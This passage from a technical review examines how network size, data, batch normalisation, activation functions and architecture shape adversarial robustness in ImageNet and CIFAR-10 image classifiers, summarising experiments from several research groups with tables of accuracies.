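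Both changes recovered almost all the lost robustness, which is good evidence that shared statistics caused the loss. The separate layers also ended up with clearly different averages and variances, and both were larger for attacked images.

The network in the first row, trained on both clean and adversarial images, was the most accurate of the four under ten attack steps. A researcher who tested only with PGD-10 would therefore have recommended keeping the clean images. By 100 steps the network had fallen behind, and it lost another 5.7 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, so its robustness may be even lower than 20.9%.

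Accuracy under PGD-2000 did not rise steadily as clean images were removed. It was 15.3% with 60% of them left in the batch, lower than with all of them, and 32.1% with 20% left. Clean images did no such harm at ε = 8, where networks trained on both clean and adversarial images with shared batch normalisation remained robust to long attacks. Xie and Yuille suggest that a smaller budget keeps the two kinds of image more alike. The largest effect they found may therefore not occur at ε = 4, the budget that most ImageNet studies now use.

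Another experiment separated the effect of the filters from that of the normalisation. Starting from the network trained only on attacked images, they retrained just its normalisation layers on clean images, and clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. They also took an ordinary network and retrained only its normalisation layers on attacked images, but it scored 0% under PGD-2000. Robustness therefore depends on filters trained on attacked images, and good normalisation only allows the network to use them.

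### Depth compared with the training recipe

Batch normalisation caused a smaller problem even without clean images. At the end of adversarial training, the variances in individual batches still differed from the running averages in some channels, so the network behaved differently in testing than in training. Using the running averages in the last ten passes of training, as in testing, added 3.0 points. The 152-layer network in the depth series includes this correction, so the series starts from 42.2% rather than 39.2%.

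The changes to the 152-layer network compare with the added depth as follows, in per cent under PGD-2000:

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing clean images | 20.9 | 39.2 | 18.3 |
| 638 layers instead of 152 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 4.5 |
| 30 attack steps in training instead of 5 | 35.9 | 39.2 | 3.3 |
| Consistent normalisation statistics | 39.2 | 42.2 | 3.0 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 4,096 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 1.1 |

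Added depth gives the second-largest gain, but quadrupling the number of layers roughly quadruples the computation. Removing clean images and correcting the statistics add no computation. Lengthening the training attack from 5 steps to 30 takes about five times as much computation, by the K + 1 rule of thumb, for a slightly smaller gain than the added layers gave.

The effect of each change also depends on the others. With clean images in the batch and shared batch normalisation, cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered accuracy by 20.9 points, from 20.9% to 0.0%, rather than by 3.3 points. Xie and Yuille saw something similar when they tried to reproduce the logit-pairing method of Kannan and colleagues, which also trains on clean and attacked images together. Lengthening the training attack from 10 steps to 30 raised accuracy from 3.3% to 23.0%, while changing from a 101-layer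 to a 152-layer network made no significant difference. Although that is a small change in depth, the result suggests that extra layers do little for robustness when the training is faulty. All the networks in the depth series were trained with the corrected recipe.

### The 2016 failure reconsidered

These results give a second possible explanation for the failure of iterative training in 2016, which Kurakin and colleagues guessed might have happened because Inception v3 was too small. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, and their standard procedure mixed clean and attacked images in every batch, a step they considered important.

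The closest parallel is the 152-layer network trained on both clean and adversarial images with a five-step attack. It was 78.6% accurate on clean images, 17.6% under PGD-20 and 0.0% under PGD-2000. A network of the same size, trained with the same attack but only on adversarial images, scored 50.5% under PGD-20 and 35.9% under PGD-2000. Removing the clean images from training therefore improved robustness without extra layers or filters, though a researcher who saw only the first result could easily have blamed the network's size.

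Xie and Yuille did not retrain Inception v3, so the claim that the same thing happened in 2016 is an inference, and several details fit it poorly. Iterative training in 2016 significantly lowered clean accuracy, but the 152-layer networks trained on both clean and adversarial images stayed within a point of an ordinary network's clean accuracy. The 2016 procedure also drew most of its budgets from below 8, where mixing did no harm in the later experiments. If the iterative runs used those budgets, mixing should have mattered less.

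The 2018 results also differ from those of the later experiments, in which networks trained on mixed batches were vulnerable mainly to long attacks. Kannan and colleagues, who were the first to use multi-step PGD training on ImageNet, also used mixed batches, but the accuracy of their Inception v3 fell to 3.9% within ten attack steps. The 152-layer network trained on mixed batches with a ten-step attack still scored 56.6% under PGD-10 and dropped to 3.2% only after 2,000 steps. Some of this difference may come from the choice of targets, since the 2018 tests took the worst result from eight attacks.

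Mixed batches therefore probably explain at most part of the 2016 failure. They still weaken the case for size as the explanation, because a procedure the group considered helpful could destroy robustness in a network of fixed size. Testing the original guess would require training much larger networks on mixed batches to see whether the extra capacity made up for the shared statistics. Xie and Yuille said they tried deeper networks because it is difficult to represent both clean and attacked images, but they trained those networks only on attacked images.

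### Size and robustness in newer ImageNet models

Most of the best ImageNet models are no longer ResNets. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists parameter counts and accuracies for its 21 robust classifiers, measured on the same 1,000 images, with ε = 4 for AutoAttack. Several come from families in which one research group trained the same design at different sizes. XCiT and Swin are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another, while ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network. Each row gives the sizes in increasing order, with accuracies in per cent:

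| Family | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 26, 46, 104 | 74.5, 75.3, 75.8 | 43.1, 47.0, 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt with ConvStem | 29, 50, 89, 198 | 73.4, 75.0, 77.1, 78.1 | 50.1, 53.6, 58.5, 60.5 |
| Swin, trained by Rodríguez-Muñoz's group | 88, 197 | 79.1, 79.6 | 53.1, 55.5 |
| Swin, trained by Xu's group | 88, 197 | 77.6, 79.0 | 57.7, 61.4 |

In all four families the larger models are more robust, and robust accuracy rises by more points than clean accuracy. This is stronger evidence that size helps especially under attack than the 638-layer series, in which clean accuracy rose slightly more than robust accuracy. The comparison is still not a controlled experiment. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about three points, though the differences between models are somewhat more reliable because every model was tested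 on the same images.

Training also varied within families. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest ConvNeXt with ConvStem saw 128 million training images, counting repeats, while the next largest saw 320 million. If anything, this makes the largest model's lead more impressive. In two other pairs from the same comparison, both models had the same number of training images and attack steps. In these pairs, slightly more than doubling the parameters raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about three points: from 55.8% to 58.5% for a ConvNeXt (89 to 198 million parameters) and from 56.2% to 59.6% for a Swin (88 to 197 million).

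Differences between recipes can be much larger. The 21 classifiers include three Swin networks with 88 million parameters, which three groups trained in different ways, and their accuracies under AutoAttack are 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%. The smallest ConvNeXt, with 29 million parameters, does about as well as an XCiT with 104 million. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained the ConvNeXt family in the table for *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, and found that even minor changes in architecture and training significantly affected robustness. The most important change was replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a short stack of convolutions called a "ConvStem".

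Many of the top-ranked models are nevertheless large. In the collection that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench, as of May 2026, the two best models at ε = 4 are Swin networks with about 197 million parameters each and robust accuracies of 59.7% and 59.6%. The best single convolutional network, a ConvNeXt with 198 million parameters, has 58.5%. These networks are about eight times the size of Inception v3. The collection also includes three ResNets that Salman's group trained in 2020. Their robust accuracy rises from 25.3% with 18 layers to 35.0% with 50, and to 38.1% with 50 layers and wider blocks.

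Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a much larger model than those in that collection, a transformer with 1,013 million parameters. It reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on small images with a one- or two-step attack, then trained much more briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much model size helped with different amounts of data. With ImageNet's standard 1.28 million training images, their base, large and huge transformers scored 52.5%, 54.7% and 54.9% under PGD-20. The huge model needed more than three times as much computation as the large one to gain 0.2 points. After longer training that added ImageNet-21K, a superset with about 13 million images, the large model reached 58.3% and the huge one 60.5%. The comparison is imperfect because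 the huge model trained on smaller images and against a slightly stronger attack in the first stage. They concluded that larger models need more training images to realise their potential.

More data also helped without a larger model. Switching the large transformer to the 13 million images, with no increase in training time, raised its robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. The record-holding model had five times the parameters of the previous leader and trained on about a thousand times as many distinct images. The huge transformer trained on the same billion-image dataset reached 69.8% under AutoAttack, so the last increase in size accounts for only 1.2 points of the 11.4-point gain.

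## CIFAR-10, 2020: a sweep of width and depth under stronger tests

Mądry's group compared only two network sizes on CIFAR-10 in 2017 and tested them with PGD-20. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks, varied width and depth separately, and tested them with much stronger attacks. Making the network seven times larger raised robust accuracy by about 2.5 points, while adding 500,000 training images raised it by about 8.

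### Training and testing

Most experiments used WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers, ten times the basic width and 36 million parameters. The largest network, WideResNet-70-16, had 267 million parameters. All the networks trained on adversarial images made with ten PGD steps of size 2, at ε = 8.

Gowal's group trained two networks for each setting and checked them throughout training with PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out images. To avoid robust overfitting, they kept the weights from each network's best point in training. They then ran the final test on the better network, using all 10,000 test images.

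The final test combined AutoAttack's two forms of PGD with MultiTargeted, an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. On two published models, the combined test's results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's.

A weaker test could have distorted the comparison. One WideResNet-70-16, trained with the MART loss, which treats misclassified images differently, scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% in the final test.

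The group also trained the baseline WideResNet-28-10 ten times. Its robust accuracy averaged 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two settings is weak evidence that one is better.

### Twelve sizes

The sweep covered four depths and three widths, each with and without the extra images. The paper gives parameter counts for the first network and for WideResNet-34-20, and the others follow from the layer sizes. Robust accuracies are in per cent:

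| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-10 | 36 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 28-15 | 82 | 51.79 | 59.81 |
| 28-20 | 146 | 51.78 | 59.90 |
| 34-10 | 46 | 51.18 | 58.52 |
| 34-15 | 104 | 51.12 | 59.61 |
| 34-20 | 186 | 52.91 | 60.90 |
| 40-10 | 56 | 51.89 | 59.47 |
| 40-15 | 126 | 52.18 | 60.44 |
| 40-20 | 223 | 53.19 | 60.97 |
| 46-10 | 66 | 52.02 | 59.40 |
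| 46-15 | 147 | 52.74 | 60.56 |
| 46-20 | 262 | 53.24 | 61.14 |

WideResNet-34-20 has about five times as many parameters as the baseline and scored 2.1 points higher, nine times the spread between baseline runs. Some networks scored lower than the next smaller one, in one case by 0.67 points, so small differences between two sizes are unreliable. The evidence that size helps overall is still much stronger here than in the 2017 comparison, though the benefit is small.

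Adding depth improved robustness more per parameter than adding width. This is clearest in the 28-20 and 46-15 networks, which have almost the same number of parameters and took about the same time to train. The deeper network, 46-15, was 0.96 points more robust when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points more with the extra images.

Depth also added more points per parameter than width across the rest of the table. Averaged over the four depths, doubling the width quadrupled the parameters and added 1.3 points, or 1.8 with extra images. Averaged over the three widths, going from 28 to 46 layers multiplied the parameters by only 1.8 and added 1.2 points, or 1.0 with extra images. Each doubling of the parameter count therefore added 1.4 points when it came from depth and 0.7 when it came from width, or 1.2 and 0.9 with extra images. All these networks were at least ten times as wide as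 the basic design, so the result may not hold for narrow ones.

Whether size helped more under attack than on clean images depends on the measure. With extra images, going from the smallest network to the largest raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by 1.2. But the smallest network made far fewer errors on clean images, so the smaller gain there removed 13% of its errors, compared with 7% under attack. The sweep included no networks with ordinary training, so it can't show whether adversarial training benefits more from size than ordinary training does.

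### Extra images at each size

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier selected and labelled them. Each training batch was half extra images and half CIFAR-10 images.

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5 points at every network size. The smallest network trained with them scored five points higher than the largest trained without them. Longer training does not explain the gain. The networks with extra images processed twice as many images in total, but doubling the training time on CIFAR-10 alone lowered the baseline's robust accuracy to 50.16%.

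Wider networks gained slightly more from the extra data, about 8 points on average compared with 7.5 at width 10. This is a weak sign that a larger network can make better use of more images.

More images did not always help. The baseline network scored 57.29% with 200,000 newly selected images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with one million. The selection took the images that the classifier rated highest, so a larger set contains more that don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The drop at one million is also no larger than the spread between runs, and raising the extra images' share of each batch from half to 70% added 1.32 points with the one-million set.

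### Where the best results came from

Gowal and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked. Their best network, a WideResNet-70-16, reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.88% with them. The previous records were 53.74% and 59.53%.

Besides size and data, the recipe had three main parts. TRADES replaces the usual loss with the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked versions. Weight averaging means testing the network with a running average of its weights from many training steps. SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU, the standard unit that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones.

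The paper measured each change separately on the baseline network. The size row uses the 46-20 network, the closest in the sweep to WideResNet-70-16. Gains are in points of robust accuracy:

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Weight averaging | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| SiLU | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | 0.88 | – |
| 70% extra images in each batch | – | 0.95 |
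| Newly selected extra images | – | 0.71 |
| Larger network | 2.44 | 2.73 |

Adding these gains to the baseline gives predicted scores of 57.13% and 65.70%. The combined networks scored 57.14% and 65.87% on the same test. Agreement this close is partly luck, since each gain is uncertain by a few tenths of a point, but it suggests that the gains from size and from the other changes mostly add up.

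Applying the same recipe to smaller networks gives a more direct check. With extra images, the recipe raised WideResNet-28-10 from 58.41% to 62.76%, and the larger network added another 3.1 points. Without extra images, it raised WideResNet-34-20 from 52.91% to 56.82%, and moving to WideResNet-70-16 added only 0.3 points. In both cases, size accounts for about two-fifths of the total gain over the baseline. At the largest size, the extra images added 8.7 points, more than size and all the other changes combined.

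Rice's group found that plain PGD training with early stopping matches TRADES. The one-point gain from TRADES also qualifies that finding, because Gowal's group stopped both methods early.

### Smoother units instead of a larger network

Changing the activation function had a much larger effect in an ImageNet experiment. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with SiLU in a ResNet-50, which raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. They trained the networks on one-step PGD images at ε = 4 and tested them with 200-step PGD.

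ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie and colleagues argued that this makes the gradients less useful, which matters more in adversarial training because both the attack and the weight update depend on them. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

To test the explanation, they kept ReLU in the network itself but used the slope of a smooth function when computing gradients. Robust accuracy rose to 34.5% when they did this only for the attack, 35.8% when they did it only for the weight updates, and 36.9% when they did it for both. These networks could represent the same functions as the original, so the 3.9-point gain from doing both came from better training, not more capacity. Smoother gradients for the weight updates also lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. A high loss on attacked training images can therefore look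 like a lack of capacity when poor gradients are part of the cause.

Extra size still helped, but less once the network had smooth units:

| Network | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-152, three times as deep | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Deeper, wider and with larger input images | 46.3 | 51.2 |

Tripling the depth raised robust accuracy by 6.4 points with ReLU and 3.7 with SiLU. The gain with SiLU might be smaller partly because robust accuracy is harder to raise from a higher starting point, but the extra depth also removed a smaller share of the errors with SiLU (6%) than with ReLU (10%). In the ReLU networks, some of the extra depth was probably making up for poor gradients. The ResNet-50 with SiLU was more robust than the ReLU network with three times as many layers.

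Xie's group then applied the method to EfficientNets, a family of networks in which depth, width and image size grow together. Robust accuracy rose from 37.6% for the smallest, B0, to 57.0% for B7. The larger EfficientNet-L1 reached 58.6% with longer training and other refinements. Its clean accuracy was 82.2%, 1.9 points below the same network's under ordinary training, whereas the ResNet-50 lost 7.1 points. This supports the earlier finding that larger networks lose less clean accuracy.

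Smooth units help less consistently on CIFAR-10, and smoothness alone doesn't predict which unit will work best. When Xie's group trained an 18-layer network on one-step images, SiLU made it significantly less robust and raised its training error, while Softplus, another smooth unit, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points. Gowal's group trained on ten-step images and found that SiLU was the best unit and Softplus was slightly worse than ReLU.

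### A formula for size and data

Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how model size and training data together affect robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generative models. They measured image quality with FID, a score that is lower when synthetic images are statistically closer to real ones and zero when they match perfectly.

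They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a sum of three terms. For perfect synthetic images, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of images the network sees in training, nearly all of them only once. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. The last term is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and it is higher with lower-quality images.

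The small exponents mean returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters reduces the first term by only 15%, and halving that term takes 18 times as many parameters. The group also found that each drop of 0.1 in the loss adds about 7.5 points of robust accuracy. By these formulas, going from 36 to 267 million parameters with the same data should add 2.9 points, close to the 3.1 that Gowal's recipe gained with extra images.

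The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N × D. Enlarging the network leaves less computation for training images. The best balance is where a 1% increase in either N or D would lower the loss equally:

0.24 × 6.69 / N^0.24 = 0.23 × 9.89 / D^0.23

Because the exponents are nearly equal, N and D should grow at nearly the same rate. The group estimated that ten times the computation calls for about 3 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. When the images are poor, a larger share of the added computation should go to model size. For the worst set, a separate estimate gave 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many images, presumably because adding bad images helps little.

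By this standard, one of the leading CIFAR-10 networks of the time was too large for the number of images it had trained on. This WideResNet-70-16 had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same computation, Bartoldson's group trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. The new network also used a larger and more varied set of synthetic images, so the better balance may not explain the whole gain. It was also deeper and narrower, and the formula can't separate the effect of shape because it counts only parameters.

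The smallest WideResNets had a higher loss on large, high-quality datasets than the formula predicts, which the group attributed to underfitting. This is evidence that capacity becomes a limit when good data is plentiful. The group left most such runs out of the fit, though including them barely changed the exponents.

The formula implies a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited size and perfect synthetic data. To find out why, three members of the group classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. Some of the images no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class, and some clearly resembled another class, so increasing capacity would not fix those errors. Both estimates are rough, since the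 formula extrapolates far beyond the networks it was fitted to and the human study was very small.

### The best results since

As of April 2026, the top entry on the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 is a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson's group, with 366 million parameters and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% for a smaller transformer, with 302 million parameters, that is not on the list.

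The experiments also allow a comparison between model size and training length. After 2,000 epochs, a transformer with 85 million parameters scored 71.31% and one with 302 million scored 72.17%. Training the smaller model for 6,000 epochs raised its score to 72.52%. Each training step took about 3.3 times as long in the larger model, so the extra size and the extra epochs added roughly the same training time. The larger model reached 74.97% only after 10,000 epochs.

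Data mattered far more. The smaller transformer scored 56.9% under PGD-40 when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.8% when 90% of its training images were synthetic. Wu's group did not stop training early, so robust overfitting probably lowered the first figure. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also found that the amount of synthetic data matters, in tests with up to 50 million images.

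The smallest network in the 2020 sweep, a WideResNet-28-10, now reaches 67.73% on the RobustBench list with 20 million synthetic images. That is nearly two points more than the 267-million-parameter network of 2020. The best model on the list that uses neither extra nor synthetic images reaches 58.09%, less than one point above the comparable 2020 result.

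## Cases where a wider network was not more robust

In the 2020 sweep, Gowal's group varied the size of the network but kept the training loss the same. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that a loss tuned on a small network works poorly for a wide one. With such a loss, a CIFAR-10 network of width 10 scored slightly lower under PGD than one of width 5. Later studies found that the distribution of capacity within a network can matter more than the total amount.

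### Perturbation stability

Wu's group split the adversarial training loss into two terms:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max_δ [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the bracket is the extra loss that the attack causes, weighted by λ. With λ = 1, the two clean losses cancel, leaving the loss that Mądry's group used. TRADES has the same form but uses its own penalty as the second term.

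The group trained 34-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at λ = 6, a value that earlier researchers had chosen using an 18-layer network. The widest network had a lower clean loss than the narrowest but a higher robustness term. To measure the same thing in accuracies, the group defined perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted class no allowed change can alter, whether or not that class is correct. An image is robust if the network classifies it correctly and the prediction is also stable. The averages over three runs, in per cent, with PGD-20 at ε = 8, were:

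| Width | Clean | Stability | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |

As width increased, clean accuracy rose and stability fell. Between widths 5 and 10, the loss of stability slightly outweighed the gain in clean accuracy, so robust accuracy fell by 0.27 points.

That drop is smaller than the variation between runs of the widest network, and it occurs only under PGD. The group also tried C&W, which uses a different loss, and FAB and Square Attack, both part of AutoAttack. The width-10 network beat the width-5 one by 0.6 to 0.9 points under these three attacks at the same λ. FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on both networks, so the wider one was probably a little more robust.

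The fall in stability can mislead, because stability includes images that the network gets wrong both before and after the attack. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of these images. At width 1, the network kept its prediction on about 91% of the images it misclassified, but on only 63% of those it classified correctly. This is probably because PGD pushes an image away from its true class, which rarely changes an answer that is already wrong. A network that misclassifies fewer clean images therefore tends to have lower measured stability, even if its correct answers are no easier to attack. In the table, the share of correct answers that survived the attack rose slightly, from 63% at width 1 to 64% at width 10.

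With the loss function from Mądry's group, the decline was more than a side effect of the measure. At λ = 1, the share of correct answers that survived attack fell from 62% at width 1 to 59% at width 10.

### Why width might reduce stability

Wu and colleagues explained the decline by the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change near a given input. If K is the largest gradient of the loss anywhere within the budget, measured by adding up the absolute values for all pixels, then

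max_δ [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ] ≤ ε · K

A larger K allows an attack to do more damage. The group estimated K during training from the steepest of the ten attack steps and found that K was generally larger in wider networks.

They also proved that, for a fully connected network with m units in each of H layers, the gradient grows no faster than √(mH). Quadrupling the width doubles this upper limit, but the gradient itself may not rise.

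The proof also applies only to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The budget, measured as ℓ2 distance, must be smaller than a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. For 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the theorem covers only tiny changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack at ε = 8 can move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. The measured gradients are therefore better evidence for the explanation than the theorem is.

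Stability can also rise with width. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports that a related measure, class stability, rose with width in four-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In eight-layer MNIST networks, it fell at first as width increased. The narrow networks had trained for up to seven epochs to reach 99% training accuracy, and the widest for two. With equal training, class stability rose across the whole range of widths.

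### A larger λ for wider networks

Wu's group then raised λ, which makes training put more weight on stability. Robust accuracies under PGD-20, in per cent, were:

| Loss | λ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| TRADES | 12 | 47.87 | 55.61 | 55.98 |
| TRADES | 18 | 47.02 | 55.43 | 56.43 |
| Mądry's | 1 | 47.99 | 50.87 | 50.12 |
| Mądry's | 1.5 | 49.11 | 54.15 | 53.25 |
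| Mądry's | 2 | 47.44 | 54.10 | 55.78 |

With TRADES, the best λ among those tested was 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. Tuning λ raised the width-10 network's robust accuracy by 2.25 points and put it ahead of the width-5 network.

The effect was larger with the loss function used by Mądry's group. At λ = 1, going from width 1 to width 10 raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points, the same gain as in that group's 2017 comparison. With the best λ for each width, the gain was 6.5 points. The 2017 comparison may have understated the benefit of width because it used λ = 1 for both networks, as well as because of robust overfitting. The gain could be even larger at higher values of λ, since the widest network did best at the highest value tested.

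Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 2 lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 7.6 points for the narrowest network.

Searching for λ on a wide network is expensive, so the group proposed width-adjusted regularisation. It tunes λ on a very narrow network and records the final ratio of the clean loss to the robustness term, ζ. When a wider network trains, the method updates λ at every step to keep its ratio near ζ:

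λₜ = max( λₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · (ζ − clean loss / robustness term), 0 )

If the robustness term is too large, the ratio falls below ζ and λ rises. At width 10, the method produced λ = 16.4 and reached 56.46%, about the same as the manual search. It took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. A network trained this way scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size, so the improvement does not come from gradient masking.

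The group also compared two 50-layer networks on ImageNet, one twice as wide as the other, both trained with a fast one-step method at λ = 1. Stability was 72.3% in the narrower network and 70.1% in the wider one. The group took this as confirmation of their claim about stability, and it does support that claim. But robust accuracy rose from 38.3% to 51.7% in the wider network with no change in λ.

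With a suitable λ, the widest network was the most robust under both losses, so these results do not refute the early finding that larger networks are more robust. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* refutes the simpler claim that widening a network is enough to make it more robust when the training settings stay the same. A theoretical paper, *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025), cites that paper among works that found wider networks more robust.

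### Too much capacity in the last stage

A standard WideResNet has three stages with equal numbers of blocks. The second and third stages each halve the height and width of the image representation and double the number of filters. The last stage of WideResNet-34-10 therefore holds about three-quarters of the network's 46 million parameters. In 2021, Huang, Wang and colleagues tested whether putting so many parameters in the last stage is good for robustness, in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*.

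In one study, researchers gave each of a network's three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with ten-step PGD. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million. Among networks of about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about six points. The standard design, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

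Narrowing the last stage also helped. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the standard network's result from each of the two experiments:

| Change to WideResNet-34-10 | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (depth experiment) | 46.2 | 87.1 | 51.4 |
| 9, 7 and 1 blocks | 22.2 | 86.8 | 54.0 |
| None (width experiment) | 46.2 | 87.1 | 52.0 |
| Last stage 4 times the basic width | 17.1 | 87.0 | 54.3 |
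| Last stage 2 times the basic width | 12.7 | 86.8 | 54.0 |

Cutting the last stage from width 10 to width 4 removed 63% of the parameters and raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The scores Huang and Wang's group reported for identical designs differed by up to 0.7 points between experiments, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Making the first two stages shallower reduced robustness, and removing the last stage entirely left the network two points below the standard one.

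Multiplying all three widths of the narrowed design by the same factor still improved robustness. Robust accuracy rose from 50.9% with 1.1 million parameters to 54.1% with 4.3 million and 55.0% with 17 million, but only to 55.4% with 68 million. The version with 4.3 million parameters was more robust than the standard network with 46 million.

At similar parameter counts, the new shape had a smaller advantage under stronger attacks. The 68-million-parameter version beat a standard WideResNet-34-12, which has 66 million, by 0.6 to 1.6 points under AutoAttack across four training methods. It also needed twice as much computation per image, because moving parameters to earlier stages means applying more filters to a larger grid. The narrowed 17-million-parameter network, however, saves both parameters and computation.

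The group's explanation again relies on the Lipschitz constant. For networks with random weights, they proved an upper limit on this constant that rises with width and exponentially with depth. The limit implies that shrinking any stage should help, but narrowing the second stage lowered the measured constant for the whole network without making it more robust. The group suggested that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, but this explanation remains a conjecture.

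### 147 million parameters against 267 million

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a redesigned network with 147 million parameters reached 61.10% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The previous record without extra or generated images was 60.07%, set by a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters.

The two networks were trained similarly, but the comparison was not controlled. Huang and Lu's group built on the record holder's training recipe, which includes TRADES, weight averaging and a method that pastes patches of one training image into another. They compared their result with the published score and did not retrain the larger network. The two networks need almost the same computation per image (39.4 and 38.8 billion operations), so the new one is smaller only in parameters.

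A better-controlled comparison comes from the same project, where the group trained both designs with one basic TRADES recipe and averaged three runs. Each row compares networks with about the same computation per image, with AutoAttack accuracies in per cent:

| Operations (billions) | WideResNet parameters | AutoAttack | Redesigned parameters | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 million | 51.66 | 19 million | 54.42 |
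| 10 | 67 million | 51.97 | 39 million | 55.49 |
| 19–20 | 128 million | 52.63 | 76 million | 55.84 |
| 39 | 267 million | 52.80 | 147 million | 56.29 |

The smallest redesigned network was more robust than the largest WideResNet, which had 14 times as many parameters. Within each design, larger networks were still more robust, but a sevenfold increase in parameters added only one to two points.

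The redesign changed both the blocks and the distribution of depth and width. The new blocks alone raised the largest WideResNet's accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.8% to 60.5%. Redistributing depth and width then cut the parameters from 270 million to 147 million and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 60.3%.

Poor tuning may also have made the WideResNets less robust. Huang and Lu's group used a TRADES weight (λ) of 6 at every size, which Wu's group had found too low for wide networks. Wu's tuned WideResNet-34-10, with 46 million parameters, scored 54.73% under AutoAttack, nearly two percentage points above the 267-million-parameter network in the table. The training schedules differed, so λ may not explain the whole gap.

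To decide how to distribute depth and width across a network's stages, Huang and Lu's group trained 343 networks with different depths per stage and 512 with different widths. They concluded that adding blocks or filters does not automatically improve robustness. Depth predicted robust accuracy fairly well and width predicted it poorly, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.22. This means that the deeper of two networks was more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider of two about 61% of the time.

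The best networks had half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, and the last stage was the narrowest relative to the standard design. With computation fixed, robustness peaked when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the three widening factors was 7 to 3. Robustness fell rapidly as networks became deeper and narrower than this.

### Deeper and narrower designs elsewhere

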